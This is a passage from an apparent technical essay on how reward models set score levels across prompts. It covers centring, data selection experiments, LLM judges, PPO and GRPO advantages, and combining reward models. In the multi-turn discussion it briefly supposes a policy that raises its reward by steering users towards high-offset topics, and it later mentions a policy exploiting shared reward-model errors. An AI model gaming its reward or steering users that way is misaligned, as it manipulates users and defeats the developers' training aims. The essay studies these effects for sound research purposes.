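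This doesn't matter if all pairs have about the same level. The reward model in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* scores mathematical solutions, and the paper reports that the penalty separates good solutions from bad ones more clearly. Zero is a sensible dividing line if every pair contains one correct and one faulty solution, but it makes much less sense when both responses are good or both are bad.

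Some developers centre rewards for a different reason, which is to make the scores of several reward models comparable. *Helping or Herding?* combines such scores, for example by taking the lowest. If each model has its own prompt offset, the lowest score may simply come from the model with the lowest offset. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) measures uncertainty by the disagreement between several reward outputs, and centres them so that arbitrary offsets don't look like disagreement. Centring solves this problem because it gives the models a common convention for each prompt, but it doesn't recover the prompt's true level.

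A result from *PerSPL* (2026), which learns the preferences of individual users, fits this account. Centring each pair by itself barely changed how accurately the model predicted choices between paired responses, but it made further training on unpaired responses helpful instead of harmful. We would expect the offset to matter for unpaired responses, because they have no partner to cancel it.

### A three-part test

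These distinctions lead to three questions about any set of scores:

1. Is the sum of the scores fixed, or do the data leave it undetermined?
2. Within what unit does this happen: a prompt, an annotator or a set of weights?
3. Does anyone later compare scores from different units?

Ipsative data are usually defined as scores with a fixed sum. The first question must also cover scores whose sum is undetermined. Otherwise, raw rewards would pass the test even though the offset for each prompt is arbitrary. If the answers to the first and third questions are both yes, the comparison depends on something the choices didn't measure.

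Suppose a developer has three prompts with four responses each, and a reward model gives the following scores.

| Prompt | Rewards of the four responses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 3 |
| B | 3.5, 1.5, −1.5, −3.5 | 0 |
| C | −1.5, −1.9, −2.1, −2.5 | −2 |

If the developer wants the best response to each prompt, the developer picks the responses with rewards of 5, 3.5 and −1.5. The unit is the prompt, and the developer never compares scores from different prompts. Centring the rewards or adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt would not change the choice.

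Suppose the developer wants to keep the best third of the dataset, four of the twelve responses. Ranked by raw reward, the top four are three responses to prompt A and one to prompt B. After centring, they are two responses to A and two to B. The third response to A originally scored higher than the second response to B, 2 to 1.5, but now scores lower, −1 to 1.5. This is the same kind of reversal that Clemans found between students. If the developer adds 8 to every reward for prompt C, all four selected responses come from C. All three versions of the rewards fit the preference labels equally well.

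The same scores can therefore be suitable for one purpose and not for another. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses a reward model to score the chosen and rejected responses in preference datasets. Checking whether the chosen response in a pair scores higher than the rejected one only compares responses to the same prompt, whereas using the scores to pick out the best responses in a whole dataset compares responses to different prompts.

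*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute utility and recommends testing reward models on pairwise accuracy, calibration and their effects in use. Within-prompt accuracy can't reveal a bad prompt offset, since adding 8 to every reward for prompt C doesn't change the order of its responses. Ranking the whole dataset by raw reward could still give a good order, because prompts share features and a network may learn sensible offsets from them. Checking this requires evidence other than within-prompt comparisons.

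## Reward levels across prompts

A reward model gives every response a number, so developers can sort responses to different prompts into one list. A response's position in that list depends partly on its prompt's reward level, which the training comparisons don't measure.

### What comparisons leave open

A prompt offset changes no comparison, and the Bradley–Terry loss shows why. If c is any function of the prompt alone and r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), the loss for one pair under r′ is

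−log σ([r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)]) = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The offsets cancel for every pair in the dataset, so r′ fits the labels exactly as well as r.

The loss doesn't push the reward level up or down either. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice, the slope of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to the chosen response's reward and +(1 − p) with respect to the rejected response's. These slopes add up to zero, so if training could adjust the two rewards directly, each step would raise one by as much as it lowered the other, leaving their average unchanged.

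Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what such data contain before assuming any model of choice. They find that the data encode a conditional preference distribution, which gives, for each prompt and pair of responses, the probability that one beats the other:

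ω(y over y′ given x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

Here P(x, y, y′) is the probability that a data point has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. A Bradley–Terry model can match these probabilities exactly if there is a positive function h for which

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

The reward is then log h(x, y). Multiplying h by any positive function of the prompt leaves the ratio on the right unchanged and adds a prompt offset to the reward. If no such h exists, minimising the loss finds the Bradley–Terry model whose preference probabilities are closest to the real ones, and its prompt offsets are also arbitrary.

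Pukdee and colleagues also give a case with an explicit formula for the reward. Suppose the preferred response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋. The Bradley–Terry model then holds with

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y given x) / p₋(y given x)).

For every prompt, this formula gives the preferred responses an average reward of at least zero and the rejected responses an average reward of at most zero. Zero therefore falls between the two groups whether the responses are excellent or harmful, so the level the formula sets is unrelated to how good the responses are.

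Pukdee and colleagues prove error bounds for the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. One condition for a small error is high connectivity, which is roughly how well the comparisons link the responses. In the classical case, where every item has its own free score, connectivity becomes a standard measure of how well connected a network is, and it is zero if the network is in separate pieces. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the network of all responses has at least one separate piece per prompt.

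### Which weights the data can fix

A linear reward model shows more precisely what is missing. Let the reward be w·φ(x, y), a weighted sum of features, and split the features into two groups. The features a(x) describe the prompt alone, such as its topic or difficulty, and the features b(x, y) can differ between responses, such as the number of factual errors. With weights u and v for the two groups, the reward is

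r(x, y) = u·a(x) + v·b(x, y).

The term u·a(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so no amount of preference data can determine the weights u. The data can determine v if the responses differ in enough ways. If longer responses always contain proportionally more citations, for instance, the labels determine only the combined effect of length and citations. Liu and colleagues give the general rule that the data identify only those directions of the weights that change reward differences. A feature that combines prompt and response, such as length when the user has asked for one sentence, varies between responses, so it belongs to b.

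Suppose responses differ only in their number of factual errors, and the model has learned to subtract 1 from the reward for each error. Prompt A is easy and prompt B is hard. The weight u applies to a feature that is 1 for hard prompts and 0 for easy ones.

| Response | Errors | Reward if u = 0 | Reward if u = 3 | Reward if u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, second | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
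| B, first | 3 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| B, second | 4 | −4 | −1 | 1 |

All three versions score the first response 1 higher than the second for both prompts, so they have the same loss. But both responses to B score lower than both responses to A when u = 0, the two pairs have the same scores when u = 3, and both responses to B score higher when u = 5.

The version with u = 0 gives a sensible order, even though nobody compared a response to A with a response to B. The model learned from comparisons within prompts that errors are bad, and the responses to B contain more of them. A prompt's average reward is u·a(x) plus v times the average of its response features, and the data do inform the second term. This works only if a feature matters in the same way between prompts as within them, and length could easily be an exception. Annotators may prefer the longer of two explanations, but that doesn't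 make every long explanation better than every short translation.

### Where the level comes from

Each step of gradient descent changes this linear model's weights in proportion to the difference between the two responses' features. That difference is zero for features that depend only on the prompt, so u keeps its starting value. If developers also use weight decay, a form of regularisation that steadily shrinks all weights, u moves towards zero. In both cases u has a definite value that does not depend on the labels.

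A neural network processes all prompts and responses with the same weights, so a training step that raises the reward of one winning response also shifts the rewards of many other responses, including responses to other prompts. The average reward for a prompt can therefore change during training even though the loss doesn't depend on it. Its final value depends on the original language model, the starting values of the new last layer, the regularisation and what the network learned from other prompts.

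These levels are fairly regular. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had each of five language models answer 4,000 prompts 32 times. They scored the responses with three reward models trained on the Bradley–Terry objective and averaged the rewards for each prompt and language model. They tried to predict this average from the prompt alone, using a linear model on an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the text. They fitted this model on half the prompts and tested it on the other half. The table shows the share of variance the linear model explained (R²), with the range across the five language models.

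| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

(A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.) Hasanaliyev and colleagues found this surprising, since the Bradley–Terry model doesn't identify a prompt's average reward. They offer two explanations, which they call speculation. A single scale for all prompts may be easiest for a network trained on many prompts with only a few responses to each. Annotators may also reject refusals whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts something in common.

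Reward levels can be predictable without being correct. For example, a reward model that added 8 to the score of every response to a cooking prompt would have very predictable levels. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used their predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the highest expected reward, after allowing for cost, and this worked better than sending every prompt to the same model. But this isn't evidence that the levels are correct, because the method compares language models on the same prompt, so anything added to all of that prompt's scores cancels out.

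### Selecting the best responses from many prompts

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested the levels against human ratings. Its main test uses HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. The test covers 378 prompts with four responses each, and each response could have a different annotator. A reward model scores all 1,512 responses, and the researchers calculate the average human rating of the 454 (30%) with the highest scores. Random selection would give an average of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73.

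The six reward models tested had seven to eight billion parameters. Three were trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings of single responses. All six did much better than chance, selecting sets with average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33.

To remove the levels, the researchers then had two small language models write twelve new responses to each prompt, and subtracted the average reward of these reference responses from the scores of the original four. The order within every prompt stayed the same, but the selected sets became worse for all six models.

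| Reward model | Training data | Share of selected set replaced | Average rating of responses added | Average rating of responses removed | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | pairs | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | pairs | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3 | pairs | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM | ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
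| ArmoRM | ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA | ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share replaced times the difference between the two average ratings. For the first model, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33, a loss equal to about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. All six 95% confidence intervals were below zero, and the models also did worse at every other selection rate the researchers tried, from 10% to 70%.

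Centring moved the selection towards prompts with poorer responses. Of the 454 selected responses, between 29 and 102 fewer came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and between 28 and 91 more came from the worst third. The raw levels had evidently helped distinguish these prompts. The models trained on pairs lost at least as much from centring as those trained on ratings, so their levels were also informative. Some of the six models may have been trained on HelpSteer data, but the documentation for Skywork-Llama-3.1 and Tulu-3 does not list it.

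Chance variation in the reference responses explains little of the loss. When the researchers shrank the reference averages to allow for it, the adjustment was only 2 to 4% and the models still lost 0.04 to 0.31 points. The choice of reference responses does matter, since using only those from Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two small models, made the loss 0.03 to 0.09 points larger. A reference average also reflects how well the small models answer a prompt, so subtracting it can remove real differences in difficulty along with any arbitrary offset.

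Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the test on two other kinds of data. For 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, centring reduced the share of selected responses that followed all the instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points. For summaries of 500 news articles, five of the six models selected summaries with less of the important content, though the interval for one of the five included zero. The sixth, ArmoRM, barely changed. Two general language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated the HelpSteer responses directly, and their selections lost 0.10 and 0.22 points.

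Selecting by raw score favours prompts that language models already answer well, so a developer who wants training data on difficult prompts might accept a lower average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that selecting from a pool in this way changes which groups of prompts the data represent.

### Training with correct, wrong and missing levels

Centring the rewards of already trained models doesn't show what determined their levels, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained their own reward models on HelpSteer ratings and varied only the information about the level.

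A model trained on ratings usually minimises the squared difference between each reward and the corresponding rating. For the responses to one prompt, this loss splits into two parts. If r̄ is the average reward, h̄ the average rating, eⱼ the error for response j (its reward minus its rating) and ē the average error, then

average of eⱼ² = average of (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

The first part on the right depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second only on their average level. Suppose two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and rewards of 2.5 and 1.5. The errors are −1.5 and −0.5, so the average squared error is 1.25. The first part is 0.25, because the rewards differ by 1 while the ratings differ by 2. The second is 1, because the average reward is 2 while the average rating is 3.

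The researchers trained one version with the full loss. For the second, they shuffled the average ratings among the prompts, so that the model learned correct differences but wrong levels. For the third, they left out the second part of the loss, so that the loss, like the Bradley–Terry loss, did not depend on the level. They used 5,239 prompts with four responses each and trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3, with five runs for every version. They then selected the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts.

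| Model size | Average ratings in training | Average rating of selected set | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | left out | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | left out | 3.20 | 74.2% |

Correct averages led to better selections in all five runs at both sizes, by about 0.1 points. Random selection would have given 2.85. The models trained without averages had the highest within-prompt accuracy, so their weaker selections must come from how they placed prompts relative to one another.

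A second experiment used response pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, for training and the 378 HelpSteer prompts for testing. The version with correct averages again selected the best set. At the larger size, that set's average rating was 0.18 points higher than that of the set selected by a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs. We shouldn't attribute the whole gap to the level, because the Bradley–Terry model was also trained on less information about differences, namely which response won but not by how much. The version trained on rating differences alone came within 0.06 points of the version with correct averages.

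This second experiment also shows that useful prompt levels can arise without any training signal for them. When the researchers centred the scores of the version trained only on differences, using the same twelve reference responses as before, the average rating of its selected set fell from 3.18 to 3.02, so the levels that centring removed had been helping.

The labels therefore don't identify the level, but raw scores still contain useful information about it because a reward model takes the responses themselves as input. Someone who scores a forced-choice questionnaire by counting points has only the choices. A reward model that has learned to recognise errors can detect them in all four responses to a prompt and give all four a low score. But if it adds a misleading offset to the scores for some kind of prompt, the comparisons can't correct it.

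It's not yet clear how much a better selection helps in practice. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training set once by raw scores and once by centred scores. Only 30% of the responses that appeared in either filtered set appeared in both. They fine-tuned a small language model on each set, and two judge models found no difference between the results. However, both fine-tuned models won only 50 to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from. Since neither set produced a measurable improvement, the test could hardly show which set was better.

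The study's main test also has only 378 prompts, and the ratings are noisy because each response has only one. The researchers lost the weights of two versions from the second experiment and retrained them for the centring test. The new versions ranked the same way in selection quality, but they put only 81 to 85% of response pairs in the same order as the originals.

### How much scores vary between prompts

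If the levels were accurate, rewards should vary between prompts about as much as human ratings do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure this with the between-prompt variance share, which is 0 if all prompts have the same average score and 1 if scores differ only between prompts. Estimates from small samples can fall slightly below 0. Adding a different offset to each prompt's rewards can change the share to almost anything without changing the Bradley–Terry loss, so training on comparisons does nothing to keep it close to the human value.

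On HelpSteer, the share was 0.26 for human ratings and between 0.45 and 0.65 for eighteen released models, including some general language models used as judges. Part of this gap may come from noise in the human ratings, which makes responses to the same prompt look more different than they are. Correcting for the noise raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable a single rating is.

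The gap is much clearer on HelpSteer2, where the share was −0.01 for human ratings and between 0.34 and 0.64 for the six main reward models. By the human ratings, no prompt had better responses overall than any other, but the reward models' scores differed widely from prompt to prompt. The ratings may have missed some real differences, because annotators rated the two responses to each prompt one after the other and may have used the scale mainly to separate them. That would make even these ratings partly relative. The two datasets also differ in their annotators and in the source of the responses, so the study doesn't establish what caused the difference between their results.

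The share measures how much the levels vary, but not whether prompts with better responses get higher rewards. To check this, the researchers split the four responses to each HelpSteer prompt into two halves and compared a reward model's average reward on one half with the average human rating of the other. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.31 for the six models. Human ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.38, so the models did nearly as well as could be expected. On HelpSteer2, both correlations were close to zero.

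Much of the variation in reward between prompts doesn't depend on what the user asked. When the researchers replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond", the scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because responses to the same prompt resemble each other in topic and style. But the average reward for each prompt then had little relation to response quality. On HelpSteer, its correlation with the average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

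Longer prompts seem to cause reward models to underrate responses. On HelpSteer2, all seventeen released models in this comparison gave lower average rewards to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings were almost the same for responses to longer and shorter prompts. A developer who filtered these data by raw reward would discard too many responses to long prompts.

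Whether centring helps depends on the data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centred each score on the scores of the other responses to the same prompt and correlated the results with human ratings across all prompts. On HelpSteer, centring lowered this correlation for all six models, for example from 0.45 to 0.34 for Skywork-V2-Qwen3. On HelpSteer2, where the ratings hardly vary between prompts, centring raised the correlation slightly for four of the six models, including Skywork-V2-Qwen3, where it rose from 0.40 to 0.43.

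### What benchmarks of within-prompt accuracy miss

Developers usually judge reward models by benchmarks such as RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks responses to the same prompt in the order people prefer. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change that ranking, so a model can get a perfect score even if its reward levels across prompts are completely wrong.

Suppose a developer keeps a reward model's order within each prompt but uses the human ratings to decide how many responses to take from each. The HelpSteer results suggest that this would raise the average rating of the selected responses by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only 0.04 to 0.06. These figures are upper limits, because the ratings contain noise that no model could predict. Nearly all the possible improvement comes from choosing how many responses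 to take from each prompt, which a within-prompt benchmark doesn't test.

Choosing a different reward model recovers only a little of this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski picked the best of nine models on half of the prompts, once by within-prompt accuracy and once by the quality of the set each model selected. On the other half, the model picked by set quality selected a set rated 0.04 points higher. The advantage disappeared when they removed the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Within-prompt accuracy excludes such prompts because they contain no better or worse response. But they matter a great deal for selection, since all four responses should stay in the dataset if they are rated 4 and be removed if they are rated 1.

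Errors in reward level also affect fixed cut-offs. The researchers set a minimum score that kept 30% of the responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same score kept between 26 and 35% on the other half, but on HelpSteer2 it kept 46 to 60% for five of the six models. This may be because HelpSteer2 contains better responses, but a developer could not check that with any within-prompt test.

Correlating a model's scores with human ratings across all responses and prompts can hide how poorly the model distinguishes between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied language models that act as judges by scoring responses directly. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Its scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores overall, which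 many developers would consider acceptable. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores reduced the correlation to 0.27.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Differences within prompts therefore contributed only about √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or 0.06, to the overall correlation. The remaining 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better responses on the whole, which doesn't help a developer choose the best of four responses to one prompt. Using GPT-5's scores to choose achieved only 21% of the improvement in average quality that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

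Coarse scoring was part of the problem. GPT-5 could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so two responses to the same prompt had the same score 67% of the time. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which response was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Direct comparison isn't reliably better, though, since it did worse than separate scores in a stricter test with four responses per prompt and a fixed budget.

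Landesberg found the same gap for all five judges in another test with 500 prompts. The best, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and the weakest, Llama-3.3-70B, had 0.31 and 0.23. Adjusting the judges' scores to fit the reference scale, without changing the order of the scores, raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed which responses they picked.

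Landesberg considers overall correlation suitable for comparing language models across many prompts, but recommends within-prompt measures when a judge has to choose between responses to one prompt. Poolwise reports within-prompt accuracy and the quality of the selected set separately, so a developer can see which one a change to the reward model has affected.

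## What policy training keeps and loses when rewards are relative

Selecting the best responses from a whole dataset depends on reward levels that the comparisons never measured, but developers mostly use reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Researchers call this model the policy and write it as π(y|x), the probability it gives to response y for prompt x. The probabilities for one prompt add up to one, so training can make a response more likely only by making other responses to that prompt less likely. Prompt offsets therefore don't affect the policy that training aims for, but several common steps make them matter again. One popular algorithm also discards the spread of the rewards, even though the comparisons contain information about it.

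### Why offsets cancel at the optimum

With π_ref for the reference model, usually the policy before training, developers maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where the second term is the penalty for moving away from the reference model and β sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known solution to this problem:

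π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding an offset c(x) to the rewards multiplies every numerator, and therefore Z(x), by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 2.0 and 0.5, and β is 1. The best policy chooses the first response 82% of the time. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the policy, but doubling them to 4.0 and 1.0 raises the share to 95%, because the policy depends on the size of the difference between the rewards.

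Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions have the same optimal policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that ambiguity in a reward function is harmless if every function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. They find that most kinds of data meet this condition when the use is computing an optimal policy for a fixed environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order of the options. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people choose the better response also reveals how much better it is.

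Skalse and colleagues add that real algorithms may never find the optimum, so it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies and not just the best one. Prompt offsets preserve this full ranking too. Every policy must respond to every prompt, so an offset changes the average reward of all policies by the same amount.

The argument assumes that the policy can't influence which prompts it receives. But in a conversation with several turns, the second prompt includes the policy's first response. If developers score each turn separately and add up the scores, a policy could raise its total by steering users towards topics with high offsets.

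### Discarding the level as a baseline

Training approaches the optimum in small steps. At each step, a basic algorithm samples a response and adjusts the policy by the reward times the slope of the response's log-probability. Suppose the policy has one parameter, and raising it makes the first of two responses more likely and the second less likely. If both responses have a probability of one half, the slopes are 0.5 and −0.5.

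| Rewards | Adjustment if the first is sampled | Adjustment if the second is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.375 |
| 102.0 and 100.5 | 51.00 | −50.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 and −0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The average adjustment is the same in every row. But with a large offset, each step moves the policy strongly towards whichever response the algorithm sampled, and these movements take many samples to cancel. Centring the rewards solves this problem by subtracting a baseline, so discarding the level is a clear benefit here. The variation disappears completely in this example only because the two responses are equally likely. Rafailov and colleagues likewise note that subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but leaving it in can make training unstable.

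Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this stage, gets its baseline from a value function, a second model that learns to predict the reward. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO isn't invariant to prompt offsets: two equivalent reward functions produce different updates when training starts from the same value function. Subtracting a predicted reward of 1.25 turns rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 into 0.75 and −0.75, but if an offset of 100 is added to both rewards, the results are 100.75 and 99.25. PPO then raises the probability of whichever response it samples until the value function has learned the offset. PPO also limits the size of its updates in a way that depends on whether the reward exceeds the prediction, so the offset may not cancel even on average.

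Wu and colleagues propose an alternative to PPO, called P3O, that samples two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards. GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. This doesn't show how much damage offsets do, because P3O, unlike PPO, also has no value function and updates the policy on whole responses instead of single tokens.

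### When the offset attaches to the response

An offset cancels only if it depends on the prompt alone. A reward model takes the prompt and the response together as input, and Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the offset can depend on the format of the response instead.

Suppose every training prompt asks for a particular format and all the responses comply. Both responses in a pair then have the same format, so the labels contain no evidence about how much to reward each format. During policy training, however, the policy may answer a request for an advertisement with a technology article. Responses to the same prompt then differ in format, and the reward model's weight on format, which the labels never determined, can affect which response gets the higher reward.

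In one example, where the prompt was for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, an ordinary reward model scored a technology article on the subject slightly higher than an actual advertisement (−3.01 versus −3.15). But when the prompt was for a journal entry about the stars, the same model ranked a technology article last of five responses. The bias may therefore change the ranking only when scores are close.

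To correct it, Wang, Shi and colleagues add an output to the reward model that predicts a typical reward from the prompt alone. They penalise the squared distance between this prediction and each response's reward, and subtract the prediction from the reward during policy training. The advertisement then scored higher, at −4.19 against −5.76. The subtraction can't explain the new order, because it shifts both scores equally, so the penalty must have changed the reward model. It isn't obvious why the penalty should remove a format bias. If the prediction matches the average reward of each pair, the penalty is half the squared difference between the two rewards, so it limits the gap between them but not their average.

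The penalty that Wang, Shi and colleagues used had mixed results. On a reward model benchmark, the score for ordinary chat fell from 89.66 to 73.97, while reasoning rose from 52.16 to 55.35. After policy training, the average score on a test of multi-turn conversation fell from 3.09 to 2.98, but it rose to 3.67 when the researchers also corrected for response length. They acknowledge that the penalty makes the reward model less accurate.

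### Combining several reward models

Developers often combine reward models to cover several qualities or to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. A weighted sum is safe because, if two models have offsets c₁(x) and c₂(x), the sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ changes by w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x), which is also a prompt offset. Taking the minimum is not safe, because a model may give the lowest score only because it has the lowest offset.

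| Score | Response P | Response Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 1 | P |
| Model 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Q |
| Sum | 4.5 | 3 | P |
| Minimum | 1.5 | 1 | P |
| Sum after adding 5 to model 1 | 9.5 | 8 | P |
| Minimum after adding 5 to model 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Q |

*Helping or Herding?* applies the same warning to the median, and notes that reward models trained on ratings of single responses can be combined without adjustment. The paper also tried subtracting the standard deviation across models from their mean. With two models the result equals the minimum, so it depends on the offsets in the same way.

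Removing the offsets makes the scores comparable but doesn't correct errors in the differences. In the same study, reward models that differed in the random seed of their original training disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Combining five models helped, but the policy could still exploit mistakes that all five shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why adding models averages out independent errors but not shared ones.

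Fixed thresholds depend on offsets too, since a large enough offset can push every response to a prompt above or below the threshold.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the same is true of any nonlinear transformation. They want a reward that stops growing once a response is good enough, and log σ(r) has this shape. For rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, the transformed values differ by 0.35. Adding 5 to both rewards shrinks this difference to 0.003, and subtracting 5 increases it to 1.46. An arbitrary offset would therefore determine how much each prompt influences training.

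Their solution is to subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the transformation:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Any offset now appears in both rewards, so it cancels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, u is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer y to the reference response. For harmlessness, the reference reward was that of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled responses.

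Transforming the rewards also changes what their sum means. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards, measured from the references, have the same sum. The sum of the transformed rewards corresponds to the product of the probabilities, which is about 1.8 times as large for the balanced response (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45). Multiplying the probabilities assumes that people judge the two qualities independently for a given response. In experiments with small reward models, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that the transformed sum worked better than the raw sum at every penalty strength they tried.

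### GRPO advantages are ipsative scores

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024, has no value function. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G responses, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each one:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Here are three groups of four responses.

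| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 1.8, 0.8, 0.8, −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

(The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is defined, a choice that *OR Else* (2026) also mentions. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G inside it would give 1.22 instead of 1.41.)

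GRPO's advantages add up to zero for every prompt, so they are ipsative in the strict sense. They also have a constant sum of squares. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that adding a constant to a group's rewards, or multiplying them by any positive number, does not change the advantages. In psychologists' terms, GRPO removes the level and spread of the rewards and keeps only their shape.

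GRPO discards the overall level of reward, so if all four responses to a prompt are harmful, it promotes the least harmful one as strongly as it would promote the best of four excellent responses. This isn't a mistake in itself, since any baseline that depends only on the prompt gives the same average update. A refusal would get a high advantage as soon as the policy produced one, but if the policy almost never refuses, the sampled groups will rarely contain a refusal to promote.

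Losing the spread can change the optimal policy, because that policy depends on how far apart the rewards are. GRPO makes a reward difference of 0.1 in one group count as much as a difference of 1.0 in another. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference. The policy then learns from a forced choice, without the reward model's estimate of how much better one response is.

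Small differences may also be mostly noise. In a group of eight where seven rewards are equal and one is higher, the highest gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, no matter how small the gap is. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* compares this per-group scaling with dividing all groups by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that small reward differences produce small advantages.

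### Does dividing by the standard deviation weight prompts wrongly?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division for giving questions unequal weight. The effect is easiest to see when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the table, the total size is the sum of the absolute values of the advantages.

| Correct out of 8 | Centred only (correct, wrong) | Total size | After dividing (correct, wrong) | Total size |
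|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5, −0.5 | 4 | 1, −1 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.125, −0.875 | 1.75 | 0.38, −2.65 | 5.29 |

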